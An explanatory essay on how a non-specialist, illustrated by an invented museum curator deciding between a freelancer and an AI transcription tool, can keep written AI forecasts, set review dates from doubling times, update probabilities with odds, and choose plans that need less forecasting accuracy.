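Good Judgment cites randomized trials in which teams of forecasters consistently did better than individuals. Those trials weren't about AI capabilities, and there is very little direct evidence, but they are some reason for colleagues to build a test together and argue about the results.

The evidence for keeping written records comes mostly from people who keep them. The AI Futures Project found it useful to write down its forecasts for 2025 and compare them with events, and its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites anyone to do the same in a public survey. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, about half of the questions in the 2025 edition were about AI's performance on tests related to AI research, so a nurse or a planner would need to add questions about their own field.

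In 2025, Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) quoted that line and withdrew it. Having the old claim in print kept him from misremembering it.

Ajeya Cotra felt that in earlier years she had underestimated AI benchmark scores and overestimated how useful AI would be, but she had no written predictions to check. When she scored her forecasts for 2025, she found that she had overestimated benchmark scores and underestimated usefulness, as she wrote on Planned Obsolescence. Scoring the forecasts corrected her view of her own errors, though her time-horizon forecast for 2026 still turned out too low.

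## How to revise beliefs and plans on a schedule

Cotra could tell which way she tended to be wrong only because she had written her forecasts down. Anyone whose plans depend on AI needs a similar record, though five lines are enough: the belief, its probability, the date of its evidence, the plan that depends on it and a date for review.

The probability should be a number. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, depending on context. The belief should also have a deadline, because forecasters whose predictions fail can claim that the event almost happened or will happen eventually. For quantities, a range is better than a single figure. Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon of 2026 was too low, but GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a work week was near the top of her range.

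Here is an invented example. A small museum has 4,800 handwritten index cards and wants them in a database. Its curator is about to hire a freelancer to type them up, and writes this record in December 2026:

| | |
|---|---|
| Belief | An AI tool the museum can afford misreads at most 10 of its cards in 100 |
| Probability | 20% |
| Evidence | One paid chatbot misread 40 cards out of 100 in mid-September 2026 |
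| Plan | Pay a freelancer £2,000 a month for two years |
| Review | Late April 2027 |

### How long to wait between reviews

The review date comes from a short calculation. If a measure doubles every d months and the plan can tolerate a change by a factor of k, the time until the plan fails is

t = d × log₂(k)

The same formula works for an error rate that halves every d months. The museum's plan makes sense until misreadings fall from 40 in 100 to 10, so k is 4. Nobody has measured how fast AI is improving at reading these cards, so for d the curator uses 3.6 months, the doubling time from Kinniment and colleagues. That gives 7.2 months. She counts from September, when she ran the test, because three months had passed before she wrote anything down.

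The table gives the interval in months for three doubling times. The longest comes from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which found that the time horizon for self-driving was doubling only about 0.6 times a year.

| Doubling time | Plan tolerates a factor of 2 | Factor of 4 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (software, late 2026) | 3.6 | 7.2 | 12 |
| 7 months (software, 2019 to early 2025) | 7 | 14 | 23 |
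| 20 months (self-driving, 2025) | 20 | 40 | 66 |

The rule assumes that the measure matters to the plan and grows at a steady pace. Software horizons have not grown steadily. Greenblatt put their doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Someone who tolerated a factor of 4 and used the historical figure would now wait 14 months, while the 2025 figure gives about 9. So the doubling time, d, should be reviewed too.

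Progress also comes in jumps. Claude Opus 4.6 more than doubled its predecessor's estimated horizon in two and a half months. A plan that can barely tolerate a doubling could fail between reviews, even if every review happens on time.

Published figures also aren't accurate enough for such a plan. ErnestScribbler estimates that METR's time horizons could be off by more than a factor of 2. A planner who can't tolerate an error that large should test AI on the work itself.

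The museum review is probably scheduled too early, because its timing is based on a figure from software. Naam points out that from June to October 2026, the length of tasks that agents could reliably do in OpenAI's own daily work grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. But an unnecessary review takes the curator a few hours, while a late one could cost months of the freelancer's pay, so it makes sense to err on the early side.

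After a second test, she can replace the borrowed figure with her own. Suppose that in April, seven months after the first test, the best tool she can buy misreads 28 cards in 100. Errors would then be halving about every 14 months, and at that pace would reach 10 in 100 about 20 months later. With only 100 cards per test, much of the measured improvement could be luck, so she shouldn't wait 20 months to test again. Waiting no more than a year between tests is sensible in any case, because a new kind of product can make an old trend irrelevant.

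### How far to move a probability

News will reach the curator before April. Odds make it easier to decide how much it should count. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. New evidence multiplies the odds by

(chance of seeing this evidence if the belief is true) / (chance of seeing it if the belief is false)

Suppose the county record office reports that a tool on sale misread only 6 in 100 of the office's old cards. The curator guesses that she would hear such a result 80% of the time if a tool could read her cards, and 10% of the time if no tool could, since handwriting differs between collections. The result is eight times as likely if the belief is true as if it is false, so the odds become 8 to 4, a probability of 67%.

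A headline that AI reads old handwriting as well as archivists do might be only 1.5 times as likely to appear if the belief is true as if it is false, which would raise her probability from 20% to only 27%. If a neighbouring museum's bad experience is half as likely when the belief is true as when it is false, her probability falls from 20% to 11%.

These inputs are guesses. Someone else might think the record office's result is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and end up at 50%, or sixteen times as likely, and end up at 80%. The calculation is still useful because it makes people ask how often they would see the same news if the claim were false.

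It also shows why repetition misleads. Five independent reports, each 1.5 times as likely if the belief is true as if it is false, would together raise its probability from 20% to about 65%, almost as far as the record office's test. If all five were rewritten from one press release, they would count as one report and raise it only to 27%.

### Five questions for a news item

A reader can estimate the strength of a report by asking who tested which model, when, on what task, and what they compared the result with. A reader could practice on *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026), a November TechRadar story about figures that OpenAI had published three days earlier in *Research acceleration* (2026).

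- **Model:** coding agents that OpenAI's own researchers use, which may differ from what a customer can buy.
- **Date:** the figures run into autumn 2026, so they were fresh.
- **Task:** AI research. Agents finished 46% of the jobs that take two to four hours. They managed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the part of the work concerned with running finished models.
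- **Tester:** OpenAI, which profits if people think well of its agents but has little reason to invent a 75% failure rate.
- **Comparison:** 46% means little without the figure for an earlier month, or for a person doing the same jobs.

This is useful evidence for a manager of programmers. It should hardly change the curator's beliefs, because she would be about as likely to read it whether or not AI could decipher her cards.

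Headlines are a poor substitute for these questions. TechRadar gave the same article two titles. The one on the web page was about agents finishing 46% of multi-hour research tasks without human help, and the one in links shared on social media was about agents stumbling on software. Two of the museum's trustees could each see a different title and come to a meeting with opposite impressions of the article.

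### What accurate forecasters do

The best evidence on how often to revise comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 people who forecast world events, such as whether a leader would fall by a given date, and could change their probabilities whenever they liked. A typical question stayed open for just under three months. The researchers scored each forecast from 0 (perfect) to 2. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question earns 0.5.

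The researchers looked separately at how often people revised their numbers, how much they changed them, and how often they re-entered the same number. The table gives the scores their model predicts for a person without training who is otherwise average. The predicted overall score is 0.36.

| Habit | Low | Score | High | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
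| Average size of a revision | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
| Share of forecasts that repeat the last one | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

The habits add up. People who made small, frequent revisions scored 0.29 on average, and those who made large, rare ones scored 0.43.

Atanasov and colleagues warn against concluding that everyone should change their mind in small steps. People who made small revisions did well mostly because their first forecasts were already good, and they were right to think that little needed changing. When the researchers recalculated everyone's final forecasts with revisions 30% smaller, accuracy got worse by up to 4%. Revisions 20% to 30% larger would have improved it by 0.3%. Even in this group, more people revised too little than too much. About 65% would have done better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones.

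People who frequently revised their forecasts started out no more accurate than others, but their final forecasts were much better. They also followed more news links and knew more about politics, so the information they gathered may have helped them more than the act of revising. A curator who opens her record every month but reads nothing new shouldn't expect any benefit. Re-entering the old number was associated with slightly worse scores, which is some reason to write down at each review what new evidence one looked for before deciding to change nothing.

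The evidence for training is stronger because researchers assigned it at random. About an hour of instruction improved accuracy by roughly 8% to 10% over a season. It taught people to start from past frequencies, combine sources and update on new information. Trained people's revisions were 12% smaller, although the course never told them to make small revisions, as Scientific American also notes. They also revised 15% more often, though that difference could have been chance.

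Working with others seems to help more. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) lists working in teams that share information and discuss their reasons among the main predictors of accuracy, along with ability, open-mindedness and time spent thinking. Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy* summarizes a 2021 paper that split forecasters' errors into bias, missing information and noise (random scatter). Most known ways to improve forecasts work by reducing noise, and teams reduce it much more than training does. At the museum, the curator and the treasurer could simply each write down a probability before they talk.

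### Why forecasting skill helps less with AI

All of this research is about politics and economics, where most things change little from month to month. Atanasov and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold where large shifts are far more common. They don't think sudden change alone would overturn the findings, since the tournament covered the Arab Spring and the Greek debt crisis. AI is a harder case because anyone who starts from past frequencies has to choose between "no model has ever done this" and "scores on this test have doubled every year", which can lead to opposite forecasts.

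*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and superforecasters had also badly underestimated it in 2022. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that when these leaders promised something within six months, readers would have done well to expect it within six to eighteen.

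That rule is useful, but it comes from one writer's scoring of a single fast period, and Naam's figures suggest the opposite for everyday work inside AI companies. A non-specialist can keep the habits that don't depend on the subject, such as written numbers, regular reviews and a second opinion, but drop the assumption that revisions should usually be small. When good evidence is eight times more likely under one answer than the other, it is correct to raise that answer's probability from 20% to 67% in a day.

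### Plans that need less accuracy

Since forecasts of AI are poor, it helps to choose plans that don't depend much on them. Suppose the freelancer would accept three-month contracts instead of a two-year one, for 5% more pay. If AI becomes good enough after nine months, the museum could switch to a tool and hire someone to check its output, which together would cost £800 a month.

| Plan | AI never good enough | AI good enough after nine months |
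|---|---|---|
| One two-year contract | £48,000 | £48,000 |
| Three-month contracts | £50,400 | £30,900 |

The short contracts cost £2,400 more if the curator doesn't switch to an AI tool after nine months, and save £17,100 if she does. They are cheaper on average if the chance of switching is above about 12%. She already puts a 20% chance on a suitable tool existing today, so she doesn't need to know whether next year's chance is 30% or 80%. At 20%, the expected saving would be £1,500.

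The figures leave out the freelancer, who would bear the risk the museum avoids and might take a steadier job elsewhere. Notice pay would be fairer, and the museum could still save money.

Some steps are worth taking however quickly AI improves. The museum can scan all the cards at high quality and write clear rules for each field in the database. The freelancer needs the rules, and a later AI tool would need both the rules and the scans. Dismissing the freelancer now would make sense only if AI improved quickly, and the two-year contract is cheaper only if it didn't.

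The curator should also decide in advance what would make her change course, before she has a product demonstration to impress her or an invoice to justify. She might write:

- If a tool misreads at most 10 of 100 fresh cards, and does so again on another 100, switch when the current contract ends.
- If it misreads 11 to 25, have the freelancer correct its drafts for a month and time the work.
- If it misreads more, carry on and set a new review date.
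- If monthly checks after a switch find more than 10 errors in 100 cards, go back to typing.

The last condition only works if the museum can go back, so it has to keep the cards, the scans and the freelancer's phone number.

Conditions like these can still be too vague to act on. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes one from Anthropic's own safety policy. Under the policy, AI has "dramatically" accelerated progress if capabilities are advancing, or the company expects them to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read the same policy next to METR's report on the company and thought Anthropic had already met the threshold. Each part of the condition takes judgment,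 and Anthropic has a great deal at stake in how it judges. Counting misread cards takes less judgment, and the museum could ask a trustee with no stake in the outcome to do it.

### The danger of reacting to every release

Testing every new model would be tiring and slow, and would probably mislead the curator. At the autumn's pace of about 28 frontier models a year, testing each one on 100 cards would take her 84 hours, at three hours per test. Suppose a tool that isn't good enough has a 5% chance of passing by luck. Over 28 independent tests, the chance of at least one false pass is 76%, compared with about 10% for two tests a year. Requiring a second pass on fresh cards cuts the figure for 28 tests to about 7%, which is why she included it in her first condition.

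Revising on a fixed date keeps her from being swayed by the excitement of launch week, but she also needs a way to respond to major events between dates. The AI Futures Project updates its forecasts both ways. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues tentatively planned to update every quarter. The uneventful *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* came out late because the group had been busy with other publications, but the group published its major revision in November only five days after METR's report on Anthropic.

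That revision also shows how one striking figure can shift a forecast too far. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures from their existing model in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Half of those reached the Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the expected date moved later, because the May figure ruled out many of the steepest paths. Someone who reads about a surprising result can make a similar rough check by looking up the previous two or three results before changing a belief or plan.

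Readers had reason to treat the report with some caution, because METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. The forecasters had good reason to respond quickly, since they were predicting what METR had measured. The museum had no plan that depended on how fast Anthropic does research, so it could wait until April.

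If a release might meet a condition already on the list, the curator runs her own test early. Otherwise, the release can wait for the next review. At 67%, the record office's result would justify testing early, because it makes little sense to wait months to run a three-hour test.

### A yearly budget of hours

Most small organisations have several beliefs about AI with different review dates. It is easier to keep four fixed slots a year, and to look at each belief in the last slot before its date, than to remember them all separately. For the museum, a year might look like this:

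| Activity | Hours |
|---|---|
| Four reviews of the record, including a look at public indicators | 6 |
| Two tests on the museum's own cards | 6 |
| One extra review when a condition might have been met | 2 |
| Scoring the year's forecasts | 2 |
| Total | 16 |

Sixteen hours is two working days, or about £320 of staff time at £20 an hour. No study supports that exact number of hours, but the expense seems reasonable next to an expected saving of £1,500. Reading AI news for twenty minutes every working day would take about 87 hours a year, and the curator might still not know whether a tool can read her cards.

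The number of hours should depend on what is at stake. A florist whose contracts, hiring and studies don't depend on AI could spend an hour each January checking whether this is still true. A college about to rewrite its courses for 3,000 students should spend far more than sixteen hours, mostly testing its own assignments.
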